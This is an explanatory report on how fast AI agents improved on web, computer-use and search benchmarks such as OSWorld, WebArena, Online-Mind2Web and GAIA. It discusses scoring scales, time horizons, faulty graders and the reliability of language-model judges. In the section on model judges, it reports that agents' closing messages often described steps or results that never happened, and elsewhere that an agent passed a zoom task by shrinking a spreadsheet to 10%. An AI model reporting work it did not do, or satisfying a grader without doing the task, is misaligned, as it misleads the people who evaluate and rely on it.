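# How fast AI agents have improved on web, computer-use and multi-step task benchmarks

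## What is an agentic benchmark, and how is its rate of progress measured?

An AI agent is a computer system, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions and observing their results. It may book a flight on a website, edit a spreadsheet or repair a program from the command line. An agentic benchmark consists of a set of such tasks, the environment in which the agent performs them, and a rule for deciding whether it succeeded.

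Researchers have built many of these benchmarks since 2023, and scores have risen quickly. In *OSWorld*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported that their best agent completed 12.24% of a set of desktop computer tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results table, lists 86.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in August 2026 on a corrected version of the same benchmark. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced a longer and harder successor, on which the best agent completed 20.6% of tasks.

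Such percentages are hard to compare because each depends on what the agent could observe and do, how long it could keep trying, and how a program graded the result. The measured rate of progress also depends on the scale used.

### The loop

One OSWorld task, quoted in a review of the benchmark by the research organisation Epoch AI, is "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." A script starts a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one) with a presentation already open. The agent receives the instruction and a screenshot. It might then output a line of code that clicks at the screen coordinates of the second-last slide. The virtual machine executes the click and returns a new screenshot, in which that slide is highlighted. The agent outputs another click, with the Shift key held down, to add the last slide to the selection, then picks the duplicate command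 from a menu. When the screenshot shows two new slides, the agent outputs DONE, and a separate program checks the resulting file.

Formally, this is a partially observable Markov decision process. At each step, the agent observes part of the environment's state and takes an action, which moves the environment to a new state and yields the next observation. The state is only partially observable because a screenshot does not show everything, such as the contents of a closed file. The loop ends when the model outputs DONE, outputs FAIL to declare the task impossible, or runs out of steps. FAIL is sometimes correct, since 30 of the 369 tasks in Xie and colleagues' benchmark are impossible. The full record of observations and actions in one attempt is called a trajectory.

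A single-turn test has no such loop. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes it as a prompt, a response and grading logic. A chemistry question stays the same whatever the model writes. In the slides task, a wrong click can delete a slide, and every later step then starts from a damaged file unless the agent notices the damage and undoes it.

Some earlier datasets fell between the two kinds of test. Researchers recorded a person doing a task and compared the model's actions with the recording. Xie and colleagues object that this method assumes one correct route and penalises the others, so an agent that duplicates slides with a keyboard shortcut could fail because the person used a menu.

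### What the agent receives and what it may do

On a website, the observation can be the page's text and underlying structure. On a desktop, it can be a screenshot or the accessibility tree, which lists the buttons, fields and labels on the screen with their names and positions. With only a screenshot, the model has to work out where "Save" is before it can click on it, a skill researchers call grounding. In the first OSWorld tests, OpenAI's GPT-4V completed 5.26% of tasks from screenshots alone and 12.17% when it also received the tree. The raw tree ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes, so Xie and colleagues had to filter it heavily.

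The actions an agent can take vary just as much. It may have only a mouse and keyboard, or it may also be able to run code and call tools, which are functions offered by other software, such as a flight search. Epoch AI judged that about 15% of OSWorld tasks need only a terminal, and that in about another 30% a script could replace much of the intended work with windows and menus.

The scaffold, or harness, is the software that feeds observations to the model, carries out its actions and manages its memory. A score measures the model and the scaffold together. The original OSWorld scaffold, for instance, gave the model only the three most recent observations and actions. Some scaffolds combine several models. XLANG Lab's official *OSWorld* site calls these agentic frameworks and describes a common setup in which one model plans and another finds where to click. Even a small setting can change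 the score. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* revised the score of an older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, from 64.7% to 74.0% on OSWorld-Verified, the corrected benchmark, after OpenAI let the model receive screenshots at their original resolution.

Scores also depend on the step budget, the maximum number of actions an agent may take on one task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% on OSWorld-Verified with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100, according to Yutori. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 27.1% with 15 steps to 35.8% with 50, but did not improve with 100. The amount an agent can do in one step also varies. In the *OSWorld 2.0* experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 could send several tool calls at once and averaged about 482 calls in 103 steps.

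### How an attempt earns a score

Most of these benchmarks grade the final state of the environment. In Anthropic's example, an agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Agents can reach the right state by any route, which is fair to unusual solutions but makes the score depend heavily on the grading program. Epoch AI found that an agent could pass one OSWorld task, which asked it to zoom out "a little bit" on a spreadsheet, by shrinking the page to an impractical 10%.

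The binary score is the share of tasks that an agent completes in full. It suits short tasks, but on a long task an agent that misses a final check gets the same zero as one that does nothing. *OSWorld 2.0* therefore also divides each of its 108 tasks into checkpoints, about 27 on average, and reports a partial score, which is the average share of checkpoints that the agent satisfied. The two scores can differ widely. The runs that produced the 20.6% binary score had a partial score of 54.8%. The scores can also rank agents differently. GPT-5.5 had a higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but a lower binary score (13.0% against 18.2%).

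Agents also behave differently from one run to the next. Where reliability matters, researchers use pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on the same task in all *k* independent attempts. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time on a task has a pass^3 of 0.75³, or about 42%.

Agents are usually compared with a human baseline, which is the success rate or working time of people given the same tasks. On OSWorld, people succeeded on 72.36% of tasks, with a median time of just under two minutes. They were computer science students who had not used the software before, so an agent that beats their score does not necessarily match an experienced office worker. OpenAI compared GPT-5.4's score of 75.0% with 72.4% for humans, but GPT-5.4 was tested on a corrected version of the benchmark, while the students worked on the 2024 version.

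### Percentage points and log-odds

The simplest measure of progress is the rise in a score divided by the time it took. With 100 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 41.4% on OSWorld-Verified and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.9%, a rise of 21.5 percentage points. Their leaderboard entries are dated 95 days apart, which gives 6.9 points a month. The dates in the models' names are 138 days apart, which gives 4.7 points a month. The dates in the names are the better guide here because the benchmark's makers tested a batch of older models together in July 2025, so a leaderboard date can be later than a model's release.

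Points have a more basic defect: the scale stops at 100. An agent at 86% cannot gain another 27 points however much it improves. Log-odds remove that compression. If *p* is the share of tasks completed, the log-odds are

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

the natural logarithm of successes divided by failures. The value is 0 at 50%, negative below it, and grows without limit as *p* approaches 100%. Three OSWorld-Verified scores show the difference. OpenAI reported those of its own two models, and Yutori lists that of Claude Fable 5.

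| Model | Score | Successes per failure | Log-odds | Log-odds if the ceiling were 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 47.3% | 0.90 | −0.11 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | 3.00 | 1.10 | 1.61 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | 6.14 | 1.82 | 3.07 |

The score rose by 27.7 points from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 and by 11 points from GPT-5.4 to Claude Fable 5, so the second gain was 40% of the first. In log-odds, the gains were about 1.21 and 0.72, so the second was 59% of the first. Progress still appears to slow when measured in log-odds, but by less than when measured in points.

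Dividing these gains by the time between models gives monthly rates. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, and Claude Fable 5's leaderboard entry is dated August. The pace drops from about 10 points a month to 2.2, or from 0.44 to 0.15 a month in log-odds. The slowdown is again milder in log-odds, but it appears on both scales. Three models from two companies, tested by different people, are too few to establish a trend.

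Log-odds also have a weakness, which is that they magnify small differences in scores near 100%. Going from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the log-odds, while going from 97% to 98% adds 0.42. On a benchmark of about 360 tasks, one percentage point is fewer than four tasks, so a few grading errors near the top can look like a large improvement.

### Time horizons

Both scales describe a fixed set of tasks and lose their use once agents complete nearly all of it, the condition known as saturation. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed a measure that can carry on across easy and hard tasks. Most of them worked at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They timed skilled people on software and research tasks and defined an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The model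 behind it is a logistic curve:

*p* = σ(β × (ln *h* − ln *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

- *p* is the predicted probability that the agent completes the task.
- *t* is the time the task takes a person. METR uses the geometric mean of successful attempts, or an estimate where it has none.
- *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, in the same unit as *t*.
- β is the slope: how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.
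- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. It reverses the log-odds formula.

When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero, and σ(0) is one half. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes the fitting. Each model attempts each of about 230 tasks several times, and METR picks the *h* and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. The method resembles item response theory, which test designers use for exams, but they infer a question's difficulty from the answers, while METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans.

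Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any other success rate *p*: *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β). For 80% that is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones, and a factor of five corresponds to a β of about 0.86. An agent with that slope and a two-hour horizon would complete about 64% of one-hour tasks, 36% of four-hour tasks and 80% of 24-minute tasks. Each doubling of task length multiplies its odds of failure by about 1.8. (In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* the typical slope is about 0.6, because the logarithms there have base 2.)

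The rate of progress is then a doubling time, calculated by multiplying the time elapsed by ln 2 and dividing by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new horizon to the old. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, at 320. That is 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, which gives doubling times of about 6 months at the low end and 2.5 at the high end. For this reason, METR fits its trend to many models instead of comparing just two.

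The formula also implies that doubling the horizon *h* adds β × ln 2 to the log-odds of success on a task of any given length, or about 0.6 with the slope above. If horizons double at a steady pace, scores on a set of equally long tasks therefore rise in a straight line on the log-odds scale. In percentage points, they follow an S-shape, rising slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again, so steady progress would produce a curve that flattens near the top of a benchmark.

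A time horizon does not measure how long an agent can work unattended, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The estimate also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. When METR replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the better results on easy tasks made the curve drop more steeply.

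METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks. The approach also fails where task length does not predict difficulty, as with questions about long videos. For OSWorld, METR had only overall scores, so it had to assume how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Most records of web and desktop agents' progress are therefore in percentages.

### Broken tasks and changed versions

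The last column of the table is based on Epoch AI's audit of OSWorld, which found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. In one task, the agent must find rental cars available "from the 10th to the 11th", but the grading program also requires a noon pick-up time, which the instruction doesn't mention. Anthropic advises that when a strong model fails a task in every one of many attempts, the task is most likely broken.

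If no agent could pass the faulty tenth of the tasks, the maximum score would be 90%, and a score of 86% would mean success on nearly 96% of the working tasks. Under that assumption, which concerns only a few dozen tasks, the two gains in the table become almost equal, at 1.51 and 1.46 in log-odds, although the second still took longer. The true maximum is probably somewhat higher than 90%, because some faulty graders are too lenient rather than too strict, the benchmark's makers have kept repairing tasks, and an agentic framework from the company Intelligence Indeed reached 90.2% in July 2026.

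Repairing a benchmark can also raise an agent's score with no change in the agent. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes more than 300 repairs. Shopping sites had begun to block automated visitors, an internet speed test had dropped the export button that one task needed, and graders had rejected correct solutions that nobody had foreseen. Epoch AI adds that the makers changed about another 10% of the instructions after that release, so scores under the same name may come from slightly different tests.

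METR's revision of its own tasks shows how much changing a benchmark's tasks can affect measured progress. METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. Its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, mainly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, for largely the same models. METR could make this comparison because it ran old models on the new tasks. XLANG Lab also ran old models on its revised version of OSWorld in July 2025. It asks users to compare new results only with other new results, so the 12.24% score from April 2024 belongs to a separate series.

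## How fast did agents improve at carrying out tasks on websites?

The best web agents completed 14% of the tasks in the WebArena benchmark in mid-2023, about 60% in early 2025 and a little over 70% in 2026. Reported success rates in tests on live websites have exceeded 90%, but researchers who re-tested agents in 2025 found that many such rates were far too high.

In *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of four kinds of website: a shop, a Reddit-style forum, a GitLab site for hosting code, and the content-management system behind an online store. They filled the copies with data from real sites and added a map, a calculator, a notepad and an English Wikipedia. Everything runs on the tester's own machines, so pages do not change between tests and no site blocks the agent as a bot. The 812 tasks come from 241 templates. "Fork metaseq" and "Fork all repos from Facebook"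 share a template, although the second takes many more steps.

In one task, the agent must post on a forum to ask "whether I need a car in NYC". The agent receives the page's accessibility tree, with a number for each element, and replies with commands such as "click [1582]". It has to find the forum's New York section, open the submission form, write the question and submit it. A grading program then finds the newest post and checks that its address contains "/f/nyc" and its text contains "a car in NYC", so a post asking "Do I need a car in New York?" would fail. When the task is a question, the program compares the agent's answer with a stored one. Depending on the task, the agent's answer must match the stored one exactly, contain it, or be judged by GPT-4 to mean the same thing.

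The best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of tasks. Some tasks are impossible. When the prompt told GPT-4 to stop if it encountered an impossible task, it wrongly gave up on 54.9% of the possible tasks and scored 11.70%. Five computer science graduate students attempted one task from each of 170 templates. They completed 78.24% of these tasks and took 110 seconds per task on average. Half of their failures came from misreading the request, giving an incomplete answer or leaving a step unfinished.

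### From 14% to the low 70s

The scores below, apart from the first, come from Steel.dev's *WebArena*, a tracker that takes many of its rows from the benchmark's public leaderboard. All are binary scores on the original WebArena, and the agents' developers reported most of them.

| Date | System | Kind | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | GPT-4 | General model, simple prompt | 14.4% |
| April 2024 | BrowserGym with GPT-4 | General model, different page description | 23.5% |
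| April 2024 | SteP | Specialised; people devised its high-level plans | 33.5% |
| August 2024 | WebPilot | Specialised | 37.2% |
| October 2024 | AgentOccam-Judge | Specialised | 45.7% |
| December 2024 | ScribeAgent with GPT-4o | Specialised; trained partly on private data | 53.0% |
| January 2025 | OpenAI Operator | General computer-use agent | 58.1% |
| February 2025 | IBM CUGA | Specialised, for business use | 61.7% |
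| October 2025 | Claude Code with GBOX | General coding agent with an added scaffold | 68.0% |
| February 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | General model | 58.9% |
| February 2026 | WebTactix with DeepSeek V3.2 | Specialised | 73.2% (listed as 74.3%) |

The last row is corrected because Steel.dev records 594 of 812 tasks completed, which is 73.2%. A score of 74.3% would fit a total of 799 tasks, so the developers may have left out 13. The table also omits Jace.AI, a proprietary agent listed at 57.1% in August 2024. If that score is correct, Operator's result five months later was only one percentage point higher, and most of the rise happened within 2024.

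A specialised system here means one or more models inside a scaffold designed for browsing, sometimes with further training. OpAgent, which scored 71.6%, is typical of the recent ones. According to Steel.dev, it uses Gemini 3 Pro to plan, review and summarise, and a Qwen model that its developers trained separately. Such systems hold most of the top places, and in February 2026 WebTactix was about 14 points ahead of Kimi K2.5, a general model browsing without external tools. These rows don't show how much a scaffold adds to the same model, because the models differ too.

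Between July 2023 and February 2025, the best score (excluding Jace.AI) rose by about 2.5 percentage points a month. Over the following year, it rose by about one point a month. Growth in log-odds also slowed, from roughly 0.12 to 0.04 a month, so the compression of percentage scores near 100% does not explain the slowdown.

Grading rules also vary between WebArena results. *Surfer 2* (2025) gave its agent extra instructions for each category of site and used a vote among five copies of GPT-4.1 to decide whether some answers were correct. Such a vote is looser than a text match and probably fairer, but the resulting score is not directly comparable with GPT-4's 14.41%.

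### Errors in WebArena's grading

WebArena's official rules for judging success failed some successful attempts and passed some unsuccessful ones. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) compared the rules' results with human judgements of the same attempts from the AgentRewardBench collection. On a sample of WebArena tasks, people judged that an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet had succeeded 55.1% of the time, while the rules gave it 30.8%. For Qwen2.5-VL, a weaker model, the figures were 33.3% and 29.5%. Claude's lead was therefore about 22 points by human judgement but about 1 point under the rules. If that pattern held more widely, WebArena scores understated how much models improved. People also rejected about a fifth of the WebArena attempts that the rules had passed.

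The problem persists with newer models. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, ran GPT-5.5 four times, under different settings, on a 165-task subset and reviewed every attempt that the original evaluator had failed. In each run, 9 to 14 of these attempts had in fact succeeded, and counting them raised the score by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. Some gave the right answer in the wrong format. In others, the agent made the requested change but the final check missed it, or it reached a valid result but ended the task in a way the evaluator could not accept. The reviewers did not re-examine passes, so their correction could only raise the score. Even the best corrected score was 38.18%, well below those of much older models in the table. This low score reflects the set-up more than the model, which had at most 25 actions per task and often got stuck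 scrolling up and down.

Another flaw is that WebArena does not reset its sites after each task, so a change an agent makes during one task can spoil a later one (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026, *WebArena-Pro*).

WebArena-Verified is a corrected version of the same 812 tasks. The software company ServiceNow first shared it with collaborators in November 2024 and presented it at a workshop in December 2025, according to the company's *A verified version of the WebArena Benchmark* (2026). Its developers audited every task, rewrote ambiguous instructions and corrected mismatched checks. *WebArena Verified* reports that the new grading wrongly failed about 11% fewer attempts by the one baseline agent tested.

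In an example from ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* documentation, an agent must find the monthly count of successful orders from January to May 2023. It must return a structured record of the kind of task it performed, whether it succeeded, and the data it found. The grading program converts "Jan" and "March" to a standard form before comparing them with the stored months, which removes many failures over formatting. For tasks that involve opening a page or changing something, the program also inspects a log of the requests that the browser sent to the site. This catches some false passes. Under the old rules, an agent could pass a task that required retrieving data from a page just by opening that page. The new edition doesn't use a language model as a judge, and researchers can regrade an old run from its logs without restarting the websites.

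The new checks also have limits. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes an agent called Baya that can call a site's programming interface directly instead of clicking through its pages. Baya can create a requested forum post this way and still fail the check, because the expected browser request never appears in the log. *Web$hell* (2026) reports results on only 789 of the 812 tasks, because the other 23 require a copy of Wikipedia that was no longer available to download.

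Scores on the repaired edition have risen slowly. OpenAI reported 65.4% for GPT-5.2 and 67.3% for GPT-5.4, a gain of 1.9 points. The same two models were 27.7 points apart on OSWorld-Verified. The most recent large comparison is in the *NorthCUA Technical Report*, published in November 2026 by a team at the company Shanghai Qiji Zhifeng. Its own tests allowed at most 100 steps per task, and it used other companies' published scores where available.

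| System, on WebArena-Verified | Kind | Score |
|---|---|---|
| NorthCUA-Pro | Specialised model | 73.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | General model | 71.6% |
| Kimi K3 | General model | 71.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | General model | 71.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | General model | 70.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | General model | 69.7% |
| NorthCUA-Nano | Specialised model, 9 billion parameters | 67.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | General model | 65.8% |

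With 812 tasks, chance can move a score in this range by about three points either way, so most of the ranking in this table means little. A model small enough to run on one good graphics card came within five points of GPT-6 Astra. These close scores suggest that WebArena-Verified no longer separates strong systems well, although none is near 100%. The remaining failures probably include both hard tasks and tasks that no longer work or are checked too strictly, but the published totals do not show how many there are of each.

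It is also unclear how these agents compare with people, because the 78.24% human score comes from the original instructions and grading. People would probably do better on the clarified version, since some of the students' failures came from misreading requests.

### WebVoyager and the dispute over live websites

Self-hosted copies of websites make tests repeatable, but they leave out much of what an agent encounters on the real web, such as cookie banners, awkward date pickers and pages that change from day to day. Mind2Web, a 2023 dataset of recorded human attempts, included far more websites, all 137 of them real, but agents worked only on saved pages.

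WebVoyager, a 2024 benchmark, tests agents on live websites. It has 643 tasks across 15 sites, including Amazon, GitHub and Google Flights, and either people or a language model judge from the record of each attempt whether it succeeded. Scores rose quickly. *Token Efficient Task Execution via Application Behavior Modeling for Web Agents* (2026) lists 52.6% for WILBUR, an early agent that used GPT-4, and 73.1% for Agent-E, which appeared in July 2024. By January 2025, OpenAI had reported 87% for Operator, and the developers of the Browser Use agent had claimed a similar result. Scores have changed little since then. *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a July 2026 review, puts several current systems at about 85–90% on the tasks that still work.

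Xue and colleagues doubted that agents had become this capable. They built a simple agent that typed a query into Google, clicked on a result and looked for the answer there. It solved 51% of a 100-task sample from WebVoyager without operating any of the websites.

They then assembled a harder live test, Online-Mind2Web. When they checked 650 of the original Mind2Web tasks, 47% were no longer valid or had outdated solutions. They kept 167 Mind2Web tasks, rewrote 24, took 34 from a related benchmark and wrote 75 new ones, for a total of 300 tasks on 136 websites. A person needs at most 5 steps for the 83 easy tasks, 6 to 10 for the 143 medium ones and 11 or more for the 74 hard ones. The Google-only agent solved 22% of a sample of these tasks. In the main experiment, each agent started on the relevant website and was told not to use Google. At least two people judged every attempt, and a third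 settled disagreements.

| Agent | Success on Online-Mind2Web, human judgement, 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator | 61.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% |

Agent-E and Browser Use had reported WebVoyager scores of 73% and nearly 90%, but under human judges they did no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. Their apparent progress was largely an illusion. Operator and the newer Claude agent both roughly doubled SeeAct's score under the same judges. Operator scored 83.1% on easy tasks and Claude 90.4%, and both lost most of their points on longer ones. More than half of Operator's errors involved filters and sorting, such as setting the wrong price range.

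A later audit, *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar conclusion about WebVoyager. It found that over 75 of the benchmark's tasks contained fixed dates that had passed, and that testers had replaced them in different ways. About 15% of the tasks asked for facts that a model might remember, such as the men's 100-metre world record. An agent that failed on the intended site could also find the answer elsewhere. On a cleaned-up set of 535 tasks that ruled this out, Operator succeeded on 68.6%. Some of the drop from 87% must come from the changed tasks, and most of the researchers work for Emergence AI, which makes a competing agent. Still, two teams using different tasks and human judges both measured Operator's success rate at between 60% and 70%.

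### Can a language model judge the attempts?

Part of the inflation came from automatic judges. Xue and colleagues applied WebVoyager's judging method, with GPT-4o as the judge, to attempts on their own benchmark, and its verdicts matched human ones only 73.9% of the time. They traced many of the mistakes to agents' closing messages, which often described steps or results that never happened and which the judge tended to accept as true. Long attempts were also harder to judge because the method required GPT-4o to process every screenshot.

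In the researchers' own method, WebJudge, a model lists the task's requirements, picks out the relevant screenshots, and decides from those and the list of actions whether the agent met every requirement. The method does not use the agent's closing message. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the judge, WebJudge agreed with people 85.7% of the time. False passes and false failures partly cancelled out, so the average error in the score was 3.8 points. The error also depended on the model used as the judge. GPT-4o gave Operator 71.8%, which is 10.5 points too high, while o4-mini gave it 58.3%, which is 3 points too low. The researchers concluded that WebJudge was good enough for developing agents quickly and should complement human evaluation.

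Newer judges may be better. *WebRetriever* (2026) introduces one that also examines the requests a page sends, and reports 97.0% agreement with people on Online-Mind2Web. But that figure covers only attempts by SeeAct, Agent-E and Browser Use, not the long ones by Operator that earlier judges had the most difficulty with.

### The newest live results

The best agents' reported scores on Online-Mind2Web are now about as high as those on WebVoyager. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that GPT-5.4 completed 92.8% of Online-Mind2Web tasks using screenshots alone, compared with 70.9% for the agent mode of its Atlas browser. Fourteen months earlier, the newly released Operator was the best agent that Xue and colleagues tested, at 61.3%.

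Other results are much lower. The best result in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) is 42.3%, for GPT-5 with the old SeeAct scaffold. *WebNavigator* (2026) reports 52.7% for a specialised system using Gemini 2.5 Pro. *BrowserForge* (August 2026) reports 69.0% and 78.7% for two proprietary agents. Its developers' own 9-billion-parameter model reaches 38.0%, according to an automatic judge.

These figures are not directly comparable because, according to Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* tracker, some were scored by humans, some by WebJudge and others by judges that the developers built themselves. OSU NLP, the research group that maintains the benchmark, keeps separate leaderboards for human and automatic evaluation. Since July 2026, developers have been able to get human-checked results from Careerflow, a data company described as the benchmark's official partner in *Careerflow is now the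 official human evaluation partner for Online Mind2Web* (Kohli, 2026).

A lenient judge is unlikely to explain the whole rise to 92.8%, so agents have very probably improved since early 2025, though by how much is uncertain. If GPT-5.4's score were 10.5 points too high, as WebJudge's GPT-4o estimate for Operator was, the corrected score would be about 82%, still 21 points above Operator's. Even if the judge were as unreliable as WebVoyager's and all its errors favoured the agent, the corrected score would be about 67%.

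The same model scored 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web, which uses live websites, but 67.3% on WebArena-Verified, which uses copies of websites. Differences in the tasks and the grading probably account for much of the gap. A person can finish three quarters of the Online-Mind2Web tasks in ten steps or fewer, and many ask the agent only to find something or set the right filters. WebArena has more tasks that change a site's data, and a program checks the exact result.

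Top scores are again lower on newer benchmarks, but by very different amounts. WebArena-Pro, which Kerboua and colleagues released in November 2026, has 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted applications modelled on services such as Slack, Figma and Airbnb. It resets the sites before every task, and 79 of the tasks require the agent to use audio or video. GPT-6.1 Sol in OpenAI's Codex and Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code share the best score, 62.3%, which is only about eight points below their scores on WebArena-Verified.

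*ClawBench* (April 2026) tests agents on live websites with everyday tasks that mostly involve submitting or changing something. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best of the eight models tested, completing 33.3% of the tasks. All eight failed the same 68 of the 153 tasks.

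## How fast did assistants improve on questions that need searching and tools?

Scores rose more on questions that an assistant answers by searching and reading than on WebArena. On the GAIA benchmark, the best score rose from about 15% in November 2023 to 93.4% in June 2026, just above the human baseline of 92%. On BrowseComp, a harder set of search questions that OpenAI released in April 2025, scores for the company's systems rose from about 2% to 91.5% in roughly a year and a half.

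### One GAIA question, step by step

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) collected 466 questions that are simple in concept but tedious to answer. Each has one correct answer, which is a number, a few words or a short list. A program checks only the assistant's final answer against the stored one, allowing for small differences in formatting and giving no partial credit.

One question asks how many people enrolled in a clinical trial on the bacterium *H. pylori* in acne patients, which ran from January to May 2018, according to the website of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The person who wrote the question recorded eight steps:

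1. Search Google for "nih".
2. Open the NIH website.
3. Type "h pylori acne" into its search box.
4. Choose "Clinical Trials" from a menu.
5. Open the matching trial.
6. Check its dates.
7. Switch to the tabular view.
8. Scroll down to the actual enrolment, which is 90.

This took eight minutes. An assistant that opened the wrong trial could go back and try another, because nothing on the website would have changed. On websites, GAIA requires assistants only to click around and read. Mialon and colleagues left out tasks that involve posting, booking or uploading because they did not want test runs to spam real sites.

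The acne question belongs to Level 1, the easiest of three levels. The 146 Level 1 questions usually take no more than five steps and one tool, though the acne question shows that this limit is loose. The 245 Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and several tools, and the 75 Level 3 questions can take any number of steps and tools. In one Level 3 question, the assistant must identify the smaller of two astronauts in a NASA photograph, find his astronaut group, and work out which member spent the least time in space, excluding any who never flew.

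People answered 94% of Level 1 questions correctly, 92% at Level 2 and 87% at Level 3, and took 7 to 18 minutes per question on average. These figures probably overstate human accuracy slightly, because the same annotators' answers helped decide which questions were clear enough to keep. GPT-4 with plugins, which let it browse or run code, scored 30.3%, 9.7% and 0% at the three levels, or 14.6% overall. This setup favored GPT-4, because the researchers chose the plugins by hand for each question.

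### When the hardest level began to move

Hugging Face, the company that hosts the benchmark, has results with dates for the 165 questions whose answers are public. The answers to the other 301 questions are private. The table lists the two sets separately.

| Date | System | Questions | Overall | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | GPT-4 with plugins | All 466 | 14.6% | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
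| Jan 2024 | FRIDAY (GPT-4 Turbo) | Public | 34.5% | 45.3% | 34.9% | 11.5% |
| Mar 2024 | Microsoft multi-agent experiment | Public | 39.4% | 54.7% | 38.4% | 11.5% |
| Apr 2024 | MMAC-Copilot | Private | 25.9% | 45.2% | 20.8% | 6.1% |
| Jun 2024 | Hugging Face Agents (GPT-4o) | Public | 44.2% | 58.5% | 43.0% | 19.2% |
| Oct 2024 | Trase Agent v0.2 | Public | 47.3% | 58.5% | 46.5% | 26.9% |
| Feb 2025 | OpenAI Deep Research | Probably public | 67.4% | – | – | 47.6% |
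| Jun 2026 | CustomGPT.ai | Private | 93.4% | 97.8% | 91.8% | 89.8% |

The April 2024 row comes from *MMAC-Copilot* (2024). The overall score for Deep Research, an OpenAI assistant that writes reports from web sources, comes from Steel's *GAIA* tracker. Deep Research's Level 3 score is available only from a promotional post, Dupple's *How Leni beat Genspark and Manus on the GAIA benchmark in 2026*.

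Level 3 scores began to rise slightly in January 2024, when FRIDAY correctly answered three of the 26 public questions (11.5%). The count reached five in June and seven in October. Larger gains came later. Deep Research got close to half right in early 2025, and CustomGPT.ai correctly answered 44 of the 49 private questions in 2026.

MMAC-Copilot answered 78 of GAIA's 301 private questions correctly in April 2024, and CustomGPT.ai's system answered 281 of them correctly about 26 months later, a rise of 2.6 percentage points a month, or about 0.14 a month in log-odds. The best WebArena score rose almost as fast until early 2025, but much more slowly over the following year. MMAC-Copilot was probably not the best system at the time, so the true pace on GAIA was somewhat slower. Scores rose most on Level 3, by 4.9 in log-odds, compared with 4.0 on Level 1 and 3.8 on Level 2.

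### Public answers and unchecked entries

Developers can tune an assistant on the public questions until its answers match, and the answers may also leak into training data or search results. FRIDAY scored 34.5% on the public set but 24.3% on the private one. The two sets have nearly the same mix of difficulty levels, and chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in fifty. The developers may have submitted different versions of the system for the two sets, but tuning is an obvious possible cause. Hugging Face later stopped accepting results on the public questions, calling them "no longer informative" on its *GAIA Leaderboard*.

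The private set is safer, but it has weaknesses too. Developers upload a file of answers, which Hugging Face scores. They don't have to include a record of how the system reached each answer, so a high score doesn't prove that the system found the correct answers unaided. The leaderboard also shows only a system's best run, whereas Mialon and colleagues averaged three runs where they could. Developers can submit again after seeing a score. JoinAI's entries rose from 86.7% to 89.0%, 90.0% and 90.7% over four versions. Among the top scores, the ranking depends on very few questions. CustomGPT.ai's lead over the best systems of April 2026 was three correct answers.

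CustomGPT.ai reports in *CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness* (2026) that it blocked its system from the benchmark's own datasets and required it to use live tools before answering. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but the reported results by level add up to the official total.

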